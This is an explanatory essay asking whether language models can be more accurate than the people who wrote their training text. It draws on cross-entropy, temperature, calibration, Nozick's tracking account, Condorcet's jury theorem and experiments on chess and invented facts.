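# Can a language model tell true from false better than the people who wrote its training text?

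## What would it mean for a model to tell true from false better than its writers?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them factual questions they once asked search engines or each other. The people who wrote the text, here called the writers, knew different amounts and made mistakes. Some people think a program that imitates the writers can be no more reliable than they were. Others think it can pool and weigh what the writers wrote, and so judge better than they did. The two sides often have different comparisons in mind, so it helps to first establish what a model does when it answers a question and what would count as doing it better.

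### How a model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In one example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives 44% to "all" and 33% to "the". (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) To produce text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it produces "Charles" and then "Darwin".

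The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training. The model predicts each next word in the collection, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer used more probable. The model learns a good deal about the world this way, since predicting the word after "The square root of 4 is", for example, takes some arithmetic.

The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the writer's word, and it contains no term for truth. Suppose 70% of writers complete a sentence with one answer and 30% with another, and nothing else in the passage hints at which group is writing. A model that gives the more common answer a probability q then has an average penalty of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7, whichever answer is true. Frequency matching means giving each answer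 the probability with which it occurs in the text.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Nearly all the chatbots that people use have also had post-training, which is any training after pretraining. Instruction tuning, for instance, trains the model on questions paired with suitable answers. Other methods reward answers that human raters prefer, or answers that a program verifies as correct, such as code that passes its tests. Post-training can push a model towards answers that were rare in the pretraining text.

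One more setting affects what comes out. The model gives each candidate word w a score s(w), and a number called the temperature, T, controls how the program turns scores into probabilities. The formula, as it stands in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides, is

P(w) = e^(s(w)/T) / Σ e^(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidate words w′. At a temperature of 1 the program samples in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already ahead: two answers at 70% and 30% move to about 84% and 16% at T = 0.5, and to about 99% and 1% at T = 0.2. Near 0 the program always gives the most probable word. The slides show why people rarely sample from the full distribution of a model. The most probable continuation of "The city of Paris is" concerns the capital of France, while pure sampling can yield "accordion Tuesday gravel".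 Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, though, so it adds no information about which of them is true.

### Asserting and discriminating

We can test whether a model tells true from false in two ways. One is to ask it open questions and count the right answers, which measures how often it asserts true things. The other is to show it true and false statements and see whether it separates them, which measures discrimination. Even a base model can take the second test. Jurafsky and Martin describe sorting a sentence into "positive" or "negative" by checking which word the model gives a higher probability of coming next, and the same method works with "true" and "false".

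A model can do well at discrimination and poorly at assertion. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4, then one of OpenAI's flagship models, for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time. When they showed it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. Some of this gap exists because yes-or-no questions are easier, since random guessing gets half of them right but would almost never produce the right basketball score. The average of the two rates, 84%, should therefore be compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

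Even with that allowance, the model clearly had information that its direct answers did not show. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If both put their versions to the model, it accepts Alice's and rejects Bob's 70% of the time, does the reverse 2.4% of the time, and otherwise accepts both or neither. These figures come from multiplying the two rates, which assumes that a mistake about Alice's score makes a mistake about Bob's no more likely. Having the model reason for longer did not close the gap.

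To study how such a gap arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight smaller open models on paraphrases of each one. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. At some stages, recognition was well above chance while production was close to zero. But recognition is not always the stronger ability. When the researchers then trained the models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one, which open questions alone would not have revealed.

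Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure discrimination more exactly in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They applied this to three open models and about 1,700 questions, using scores from a classifier they trained on the models' internal activity. In 9% of the questions, the true answer outscored every wrong candidate but appeared in none of the 1,000 answers they sampled. Because the classifier reads internal activity, this shows what an outsider with such a classifier could extract from a model, which may be much more than any user would see.

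### Better than whom?

Whether a model does "better" depends on what we compare it with. There are at least four options: the average writer, the best writer, the majority answer, and an expert in the field. A small example shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose the writers disagree about ten statements. On six statements, 70% of the writers are right, and on the other four, only 30% are. The average writer then scores (6 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3) / 10, or 54%. A frequency-matching model at a temperature of 1 also scores 54%, because it in effect draws each answer from the writers' answers. Near a temperature of 0, the same model always gives the majority answer, which is right on six statements, so it scores 60%. A specialist who is right on nine statements scores 90%, which is higher than the average writer and the model at either temperature.

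| Judge | The six statements | The four statements | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writer | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Frequency-matching model, temperature 1 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Same model, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Same model, temperature near 0 (the majority answer) | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Specialist | right on nine in all | | 90% |

So does the model at low temperature judge better than its writers? It beats the average writer, ties with the majority answer and falls far short of the specialist. All three verdicts are correct, and people who argue about the matter without naming a yardstick may not be disagreeing at all. The gain over the average writer is also a fragile one. Lowering the temperature helped on the six statements and removed every right answer on the four. Had most writers been wrong on six statements and right on four, the average writer would have scored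 46% and the majority answer 40%. (Voting theorems state when pooling helps and when it hurts.)

The best writer is the person with the highest score on the whole list, who may not be the domain expert for a given statement. If all ten statements concern kidney disease, a kidney specialist may well be both. If they come from ten different fields, the best writer might get seven right, while ten experts, each answering only in their own field, might get nine right between them. A model that got eight right would then have beaten everyone who wrote its training text, but a reader with a question in one of those fields would still, on average, do better to ask the expert.

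A score also applies only to a particular list of statements. Reliability usually means the share of a source's outputs that are true, but P.D. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that no such figure makes sense for chatbots in general. The rate changes with the system, the version, the topic and the wording of the question, so a comparison between a model and anybody else should hold all of these fixed. Magnus also holds that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world that the discourse is about. Even if he is right, the effect on the score is unclear, because a good enough model of discourse might include which kinds of writers tend to be right about which topics.

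### Confidence and calibration

Judges also differ in how sure they are, and a model's probabilities are a natural measure of its confidence. A judge is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

The frequency-matching model in the example fails this test. It gives 70% to the majority answer on all ten statements, but the majority answer is right on only six. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two numbers to explain why pretraining should remove such errors. A model that is 70% confident where it is 60% accurate could reduce its penalty just by lowering its confidence, and training is likely to make such an easy improvement.

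The argument depends on where the correct answers come from, and during pretraining the "correct" word is the one the writer used. In the ten-statement example, the writers give the majority answer 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated about what writers will say but overconfident about what is true. Pretraining does not correct this overconfidence. The two kinds of calibration coincide only where the text mostly agrees with the facts.

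Trivia and mathematics problems with known answers are presumably close to that favourable case. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on such problems in more than 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even very small ones, but post-trained models were often overconfident.

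A judge can be well calibrated without being good at telling true from false. One who puts 60% on the majority answer for each of the ten statements is perfectly calibrated over the list but cannot tell which four of those answers are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found no link between the base models' accuracy and their calibration when the models answered without first working through the problem.

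### Would the text have been different?

A judge can also be right by accident. A writer who repeats whatever a newspaper prints will be right whenever the newspaper is, and a high score on one list may not carry over to the next. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposed a way to separate knowledge from lucky true belief. A person knows a claim, on his account, when four conditions hold:

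1. The claim is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. If the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If the claim were true, the person would believe it.

When the third and fourth conditions hold, the belief "tracks the truth". The fourth adds to the first two by covering situations slightly different from the actual one. Nozick borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Harman in which newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then falsely deny it. Someone who misses the denials still believes, correctly, that the dictator is dead, but does not know it, because anyone who had seen the denials would have believed them. A model whose training text happened to include the first reports but not the denials would also be right by accident.

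Whether models have beliefs is disputed, but we can apply the test without settling that. We need to know whether the model gives a claim a higher probability than its denial, and whether it would still do so if the claim were false. Nozick added that the method of forming the belief must stay the same across the situations compared. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) retells the case that led Nozick to this condition. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and lied to her. She knows that he is well, because looking at him would have revealed an illness. For a model that has only its training to go on, the method is training on whatever people would have written, so the test is whether the training text would have differed if the claim had been false.

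If the capital of France were Lyon rather than Paris, the training text would surely have been different, because countless documents would have named Lyon. When people repeat a legend because it is a good story, the text would have been much the same whether or not the legend was true, so a model that endorses the legend is right only if it happens to be true. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes the related point that training can pass on the effects of past corrections, but these bear on truth only if people made the corrections by checking against the facts. A large body of propaganda leaves equally durable traces, though party discipline or success with an audience shaped it.

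Reynolds adds that changes in the world after training cannot reach the model unless someone supplies new information, for example through a search tool. This is right for surprises, but less clear for events that have causes in the past. Barrington gives the example of someone who sees lightning and expects thunder. Without the lightning, there would have been neither the thunder nor the expectation. Similarly, text from before the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data, may describe the causes of later events.

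Most epistemologists now reject Nozick's third condition as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Barrington gives a counterexample. He knows that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he drank the hemlock, but he would believe this even if Socrates had been. The condition is also hard to apply to theorems, because there is no situation in which a theorem is false. These are reasons not to define what a model knows by tracking, but they are much weaker objections to using tracking to test whether a model's right answers on ordinary factual claims depend at all on the facts.

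Used that way, it shows what the scores in the ten-statement example conceal, which is that the text as a whole can track the truth even where the majority answer does not. On four of the statements, 70% of the writers are wrong. Those writers may be repeating a common belief that they would have written down whatever the facts were, while the other 30% looked into the matter and would have written something different if the facts had been different. A judge able to recognise which part of the text depends on the facts in this way could be right on all ten.

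## Why think a model can be only as reliable as its writers?

The argument for a limit starts with the pretraining penalty, which doesn't depend on whether the text is true. A model that has learned perfectly should therefore be wrong about as often as its writers were. Part of this argument is a theorem, and much of the disagreement is about how broadly the theorem applies.

### The derivation

Take a single prompt x, such as a question about the boiling point of ethanol. Let p(y|x) be the share of the training text in which answer y follows that prompt, and let q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to y. The model's average penalty on this prompt, called the cross-entropy, is

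H(p, q) = −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. By a standard identity, which *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses in its account of pretraining, the penalty has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), with H(p) = −Σ p log p and D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

H(p), the entropy, measures how much the writers' answers vary, and nothing the model does can change it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' frequencies. It is never negative. Since log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t,

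−D(p‖q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0,

and D is zero only when q equals p for every answer. The penalty is therefore lowest under frequency matching, however many different answers the writers gave.

Now let C be the set of true answers. An answer sampled at a temperature of 1 is true with probability

Σ q(y|x) = Σ p(y|x), summing over the answers y in C.

The right-hand side is the share of the writers' answers that are true. C enters only in this last step, after training is over.

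*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a comparison with the best writer. It assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question. A perfect learner's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, and its score is the average of their scores. Three experts who are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time produce a model that is right 60% of the time. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so at a temperature of 1 this model never beats the best expert.

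The proof assumes unlimited text and a model able to fit any pattern in it. Real models fall short of this by an unknown amount. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that the cross-entropy of the company's models on its own code is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Each figure is the sum of H(p) and D, and because the entropy of the code is unknown, we can't work out how much of the remaining penalty is due to the model. Small mismatches may also matter more in long passages. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, even a low cross-entropy guarantees little about a model's long outputs, so the equation is a better guide to short answers than to essays.

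### A reason for trust or a reason for doubt

People use the same result to support opposite attitudes. Optimists argue that writers mostly get ordinary facts right, so the model mostly will too. If 98% of the passages that give the boiling point of ethanol give it correctly, then 98% of sampled answers should be correct, and we don't need a theory of machine understanding to explain why.

A real model can do worse than its writers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that we should expect base models to produce falsehoods even if their training text contains none. A model that matched the text exactly would avoid this, but it would need an impossibly large amount of text. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement when the model gives it a high enough probability, then tests the classifier on an even mixture of valid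 statements and errors. The model generates errors at least about twice as often as the classifier misjudges statements in this test.

A model cannot work out a birthday it has not read, because no pattern connects a name to a date. The share of birthdays that occur exactly once in a text is a standard estimate of the share that the text leaves out. If 20% occur once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most people who do not know Kalai's birthday never write anything about it, so on facts like this the model is less reliable than the people it learned from.

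Sceptics argue that a system that reproduces true and false statements alike has no means of its own to tell them apart. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) present a psychological version of this view in *Imitation versus Innovation*. They contrast truth-seeking, in which a learner checks ideas against the world and revises them, with transmission, which passes ideas on faithfully whether or not they are true. Human culture needs both, since copying is useful only if somebody has discovered something worth copying. They argue that language models are a powerful technology for transmission, like writing, print and libraries.

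They tested this by asking children, adults and models to solve problems without the usual tool. For example, someone who has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The plant pot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-3.5, an early Claude and several other models were nearly as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one, and often chose the lid. The models also did poorly at working out which blocks set off an unfamiliar machine, which four-year-olds did by trying the blocks.

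These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for a permanent limit. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the tasks measure how often models invent claims more than how well they judge which claims are true. The theory also predicts that a larger model trained on the same kind of text would keep failing, which a test of one generation of models cannot show.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, widen the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A price summarises what countless buyers and sellers know, and a model similarly summarises a huge body of text, losing detail in the process. They write that models have "no conception of truth and falsity" and work best on matters common in the training text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier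 applicants.

The analogy with prices does not really support a ceiling on reliability, though. A price can reflect a shortage that hardly any buyers know about, and Farrell and colleagues say that such summaries go beyond what individuals know. They also suggest that models could reveal patterns in human knowledge that no one has seen. Their view implies that models depend on people to discover things, but it leaves open whether the summary can be more accurate than the people.

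*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) goes further and describes a model's outputs as variations on a statistical average text, with no knowledge behind them. But the derivation shows only which outputs training favours. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares the sceptics' inference to saying that people doing arithmetic are really thinking about reproduction, because evolution selected them for reproducing. He describes Anthropic research which found that Claude predicts line breaks by tracking its position in the line with curves in a six-dimensional space. Nobody could have guessed this from the training penalty. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. This argument doesn't show that any model does so, and evidence for that has to come from examining a model's internal workings.

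### Can a user find out how reliable the answer is?

Even someone who equates a model's reliability with its writers' needs to know how often those writers were right on the question at hand. Magnus, who holds that no single reliability figure makes sense for chatbots, also doubts that users can judge answers with the checks they apply to other sources. No authority vouches for a chatbot's answer, and a model can reproduce an expert's style whether or not the content is true. A reader can reject an absurd answer but cannot treat a plausible one as a sincere report. Publishing the system's details would not help much, since a reader who knew them all would still not know how likely an answer was to be true.

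People often test a source on what they already know and then trust it a little further. Magnus tried this with ChatGPT in 2023. It gave a fairly good account of the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science. When asked about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label found in only a handful of papers, it at one point credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A human expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. The derivation suggests that a model is different because its accuracy depends on what people wrote about each question and can drop sharply from one question to the next.

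Magnus sees little value in asking a chatbot the same question several times. He is right about mistakes that most writers share, since the model will repeat them. But repetition is more useful for catching invented details than he allows. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so even a reader who knew nothing about him could tell that its answers were unreliable. Agreement between answers is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because it may only show that the writers agreed.

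### Choosing the most probable answer

The equation applies to answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A temperature near 0 helped in the ten-statement example, but it would have hurt if most writers had been wrong on most of the statements. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures can make a model outperform its best expert when the experts' most common answers are good enough, and they trained chess models that played better than anyone in the training games.

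The most probable words may also fail to give the majority answer. Suppose 60% of writers are right but use three phrasings that begin with different words, each used by 20% of all writers. The other 40% make the same mistake in the same words. A program that always picks the most probable next word will then begin the wrong answer. Matching the text is therefore different from choosing well from it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction for artificial languages, where a model can pick the right symbol every time while getting the probabilities wrong.

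Training can also concentrate probability on fewer continuations. If a problem has many correct solutions, cross-entropy pushes a model to reproduce the full range of expert solutions, while a user needs only one that works. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports better results in mathematics and programming from adding a term that penalises spreading probability over many continuations. The limit on accuracy therefore applies only to sampling from a model that matches its training text. Changing the sampling or the training penalty removes the limit, and accuracy can then rise or fall.

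### What people write and what they believe

The p in the derivation is the share of the text that is right, which can be very different from the share of people who are right. If nine people each state a true belief once and a tenth writes 21 posts disagreeing, 90% of the people are right but only 9 of the 30 passages are, so a model that matches the text will be right 30% of the time. Copying has the same effect, because each new version of a story counts again even if nobody has checked it.

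Much text does not express what its writer believes. Liars write what they want others to believe, and novelists write statements they know to be false. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares text from two versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. About half the sampled text from the version trained on Wikipedia read like a gentleman scientist of the Enlightenment, while the full version, whose training text included novels, produced many different voices. Fiction probably does little harm to a model's answers to plain factual questions, because the wording of such questions makes a fictional continuation unlikely. Lies are harder to exclude, since a good lie looks like an honest statement.

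Differences in who chooses to write about a subject can also make the text more reliable than public opinion. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) stresses that people stake some of their reputation on what they assert, and that most will admit to knowing nothing about crop rotation if asked. Those people rarely write about crop rotation, which leaves the subject to others who know more. Exciting falsehoods make the text less reliable, because newspapers report a supposed discovery but don't regularly report that nothing has been discovered. The same essay recalls the news that somebody had deciphered the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, which followed similar announcements one month and two months earlier.

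The result about the best expert can fail when experts write mostly about what they know best. Suppose a kidney specialist is right on 90% of questions about kidneys and 50% of questions about hearts, and a heart specialist is the reverse. Each writes 90% of the passages about their own field and 10% of those about the other. On either subject, a model that matches the text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. Each specialist, tested equally on both subjects, scores 70%. The model beats both specialists at a temperature of 1, with no voting and no training beyond prediction. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and they note that the result may fail without that assumption.

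The prompt matters for the same reason. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever rejected the idea that predicting text can only match human performance. He suggested asking a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. The derivation also covers this prompt, but the frequencies are now those of text that follows a description of a wise person. That text is probably better than average, though many people with a reputation for wisdom have written things that are false.

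We can therefore defend only a narrower claim, that a sampled answer is as likely to be true as the text that would follow that particular prompt. This holds whatever the writers of that text believed and however often they are right about other things.

### When the world decides the next word

The examples so far have concerned questions on which writers hold opinions, but a scientist who writes down a temperature is usually reporting what the thermometer showed. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting such text can be much harder than writing it. He imagines a list where each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. News stories and the results sections of scientific papers are similar, since their writers often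 could not have guessed what would happen.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors facing an unknown disease write down each patient's history and symptoms without understanding them. A model can best predict that a bat farmer with a cough will later develop a fever if it has something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

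This changes the meaning of the derivation more than the mathematics. Suppose researchers test 100 drugs. They could have guessed 60 of the outcomes correctly before the trials, and they report 95 correctly afterwards. A model that could predict every report from the description of the trial would also be right about 95 drugs, so it would be exactly as reliable as its writers on those prompts, as the equation requires. But the writers were right because they had seen the results, while the model would have to infer the same answers.

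Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning from trial and error, rejects this kind of argument. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. But when people report outcomes honestly, predicting what they would say is nearly the same task as predicting what will happen. Sutton's claim that a model does not learn from what happens after it generates text is stronger, because a pretrained model cannot run the trial and correct itself.

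The argument's implications for actual models are less clear. Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human, but several readers replied under his post that this proves less than it seems to. Predicting the signals in a person's retina perfectly would also take more than human ability, yet people manage without it. The argument shows that a model can keep lowering its penalty by improving beyond the human level, but not how far training will take it. Yudkowsky himself did not expect the model to factor large numbers.

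OpenAI's figures are some evidence that training can make a model quite capable. The model with a cross-entropy of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, many of them answers to questions that its writers had left open. This is hard to explain if such a system can work out only what people can. But OpenAI also uses later training to bring out these abilities, so learning to predict text may not be the only cause. Lower cross-entropy also does not always mean greater accuracy, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

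A model's writing can also be less reliable than its abilities would allow. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who plays a person so well that she makes that person's mistakes, without being prone to them herself. If the comparison holds, a model could write an error that it is able to recognise, because a writer would have made that error next.

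## How can a model become more accurate than the writers it learned from?

A model that gives each answer as often as the writers it learned from will make their mistakes at the same rate. To do better, it has to favour right answers over wrong ones, even though nothing in the text marks which are right. The simplest way is to choose the majority's answer, and mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century under what conditions this works.

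### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, studied how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose n people vote on a yes-or-no question, where n is odd. Each person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is then right with probability

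P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k, the number of people who are right, runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

| Number of voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% | Each right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote of 101 writers who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. If each writer is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, which is much worse than a single writer.

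Adding two people to a group can change the outcome only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. They correct a wrong majority p/(1 − p) times as often as they overturn a right one, or 1.5 times as often when p is 0.6. Adding people therefore helps whenever p is above one half. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet used the result to argue that a decision is more likely to be correct when more people take part. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) also proves that if all the voters are equally reliable, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, no way of combining their votes makes fewer mistakes than majority voting.

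The theorem assumes that voters are equally competent, independent, and more likely to be right than wrong, and that they choose between two options (*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, 2026). Real writers don't fit these assumptions very well. The limit to two options matters least, and *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024) extends the theorem to more. With many possible answers, the right one can win even when most people are wrong. If 30% of writers give the right answer and the rest split evenly among seven wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 10%, so the right one wins.

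Independence is much harder to defend. In *Jury Theorems*, the philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but they argue that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. A thousand writers who learned the same mistake from the same textbook don't cast a thousand independent votes. Chatbots could make writers even less independent if people repeat what a model told them and later models learn from that text. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues analyse a system that keeps learning from people's beliefs. They find that if it updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of settings.

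### How a low temperature takes the vote

Near a temperature of 0, a model that matches the frequencies of answers in its training text gives the majority answer, as it did in the ten-statement example, even though it never counts votes. Suppose it learned from 101 writers who use the same words for the same answer, make independent errors and are each right 60% of the time. The model will be right on about 60% of questions at a temperature of 1, and on about 98% at a temperature near 0.

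Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can become more accurate than the writer it learned from, even when there is only one. For example, a clerk might usually copy the right figure but sometimes hit a random key. If the clerk copies each figure many times, the right one will be the most common, and a model trained on these copies will make fewer mistakes than the clerk at a low enough temperature.

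They also prove a version for specialists who know one field and guess in the others. Suppose a doctor, a lawyer and an engineer answer four-option questions, a third of them from each field. Each scores 100% in their own field and 25% by guessing in the other two, or 50% overall. On a medical question, the right answer gets half of all the answers, because the doctor always picks it and the other two sometimes guess it, while each wrong answer gets a sixth. At a temperature of 1, a model trained on all three would score 50%, the same as each specialist. Near 0, it would score 100%, even without labels showing who gave each answer. But this depends on the lawyer and the engineer guessing at random. If both believed the same medical myth, the myth would get two thirds of the answers.

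### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict the next character in written records of chess games. The records came from a collection of about a billion games on the site Lichess, and each model trained only on games by players rated up to a certain level. The researchers gave the models no board, list of rules or player ratings. They then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength.

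At a temperature of 0.001, the model that learned from players rated up to 1000 and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. On rating scales of this kind, a player with a 500-point advantage can expect to win roughly 95% of the points. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the best players it learned from, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues compared the 1000 model's moves at low temperature with the moves it would have made at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and in some positions by more than five percentage points. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This is what we would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves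 but sometimes blunder, each in a different way, because a vote among them would remove the blunders.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 play like 1500 players who make random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500 players compared with 2000 players. Stronger players make more similar moves, so a vote among them corrects fewer mistakes. The game records are consistent with this, since the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. The explanation is only plausible, because the comparison involved just three sets of games and the researchers could not measure variety in the middle of games, where most positions occur only once. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* also attributes the gain to the diversity of mediocre players, much of which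 it describes as noise.

Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature of several language models, and the models answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately. This shows that random sampling adds mistakes, but not that the models understood the passages better than people do. The researchers say the chess result shows that errors were removed and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

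### Specialists, combinations and patterns nobody noticed

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) describes five ways an imitator could surpass people, including voting. He also distinguishes four standards for surpassing them. A computer could make smaller errors than people make on average, than the average of their answers, or than the best person. The fourth and most demanding standard is to do better than whoever does best on each question. Voting cannot meet this standard, because whenever the winning answer is right, at least one person gave that answer.

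Specialisation cannot meet it either, but can easily produce a model that surpasses every individual. A model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist knows more than either. This effect let a model surpass both the kidney specialist and the heart specialist, who each wrote 90% of the passages in their own field. Cunningham stresses that this depends heavily on people writing about what they know. If both specialists had written equally often about both organs, the model would have been right 70% of the time instead of 86%, which is far worse than asking the right specialist.

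In some fields, the people who write the most are the least knowledgeable. Cunningham predicted that models would do badly on astrology for this reason. When he asked GPT-4 in October 2023 about people born under Virgo, it listed their supposed traits as facts.

A model has to combine what different people wrote to go beyond what anyone knows. Cunningham gives an algebraic example, which we can adapt to two gardeners. Both know that a plant grows 8 centimetres a month with fertiliser and a lamp. One finds that it grows 4 centimetres without the fertiliser, and the other that it grows 6 without the lamp. Neither has tried removing both. A reader of both reports can work out that fertiliser adds 4 centimetres and the lamp adds 2, so the plant should grow 2 centimetres with neither. This holds only if the effects add up. If the plant needs the lamp to use the fertiliser, the prediction will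 be wrong even though both gardeners reported accurately.

A model might also notice a pattern that its writers missed, as with the doctors' notes on an unknown disease. Cunningham's example is a cycle in astronomical records. If a model trained on those records were asked where Venus will be on a certain date, it might answer as an astronomer would, without using the cycle. But if we gave it the beginning of an observation record for that date, it might use the cycle to complete the record. The wording of the prompt would determine whether we learned what people believed or what their observations implied. His last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise good writing that they could not produce, and training on their ratings can draw on that skill.

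In 2023, Cunningham found little evidence that language models had met the most demanding standard. He pointed out that many tests could not have shown this, because they score models against people's answers. OpenAI's recent proofs of open mathematical problems do meet the standard, but those models did not learn only by imitation. Cunningham's follow-up, *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), suggests that models have more data than any person but are worse at extending it to new cases, which would make them better than people at common tasks and worse at rare ones.

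### An experiment with invented facts

These mechanisms are hard to separate in real training text because nobody knows what each writer knew. So in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an artificial world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace every name with an invented one, so that no model could have read the facts before. The world contains about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and about 54,500 facts linking them.

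The researchers then created simulated experts, each with its own version of the network in which some facts were right and others wrong. They made a fact wrong by replacing an entity with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The experts wrote short paragraphs of sentences like "The capital of X is Y", and the researchers trained a model on these paragraphs. To test the model, they gave it the beginning of each true sentence and checked whether it supplied the right ending. They used this setup to study three ways a model can surpass its sources.

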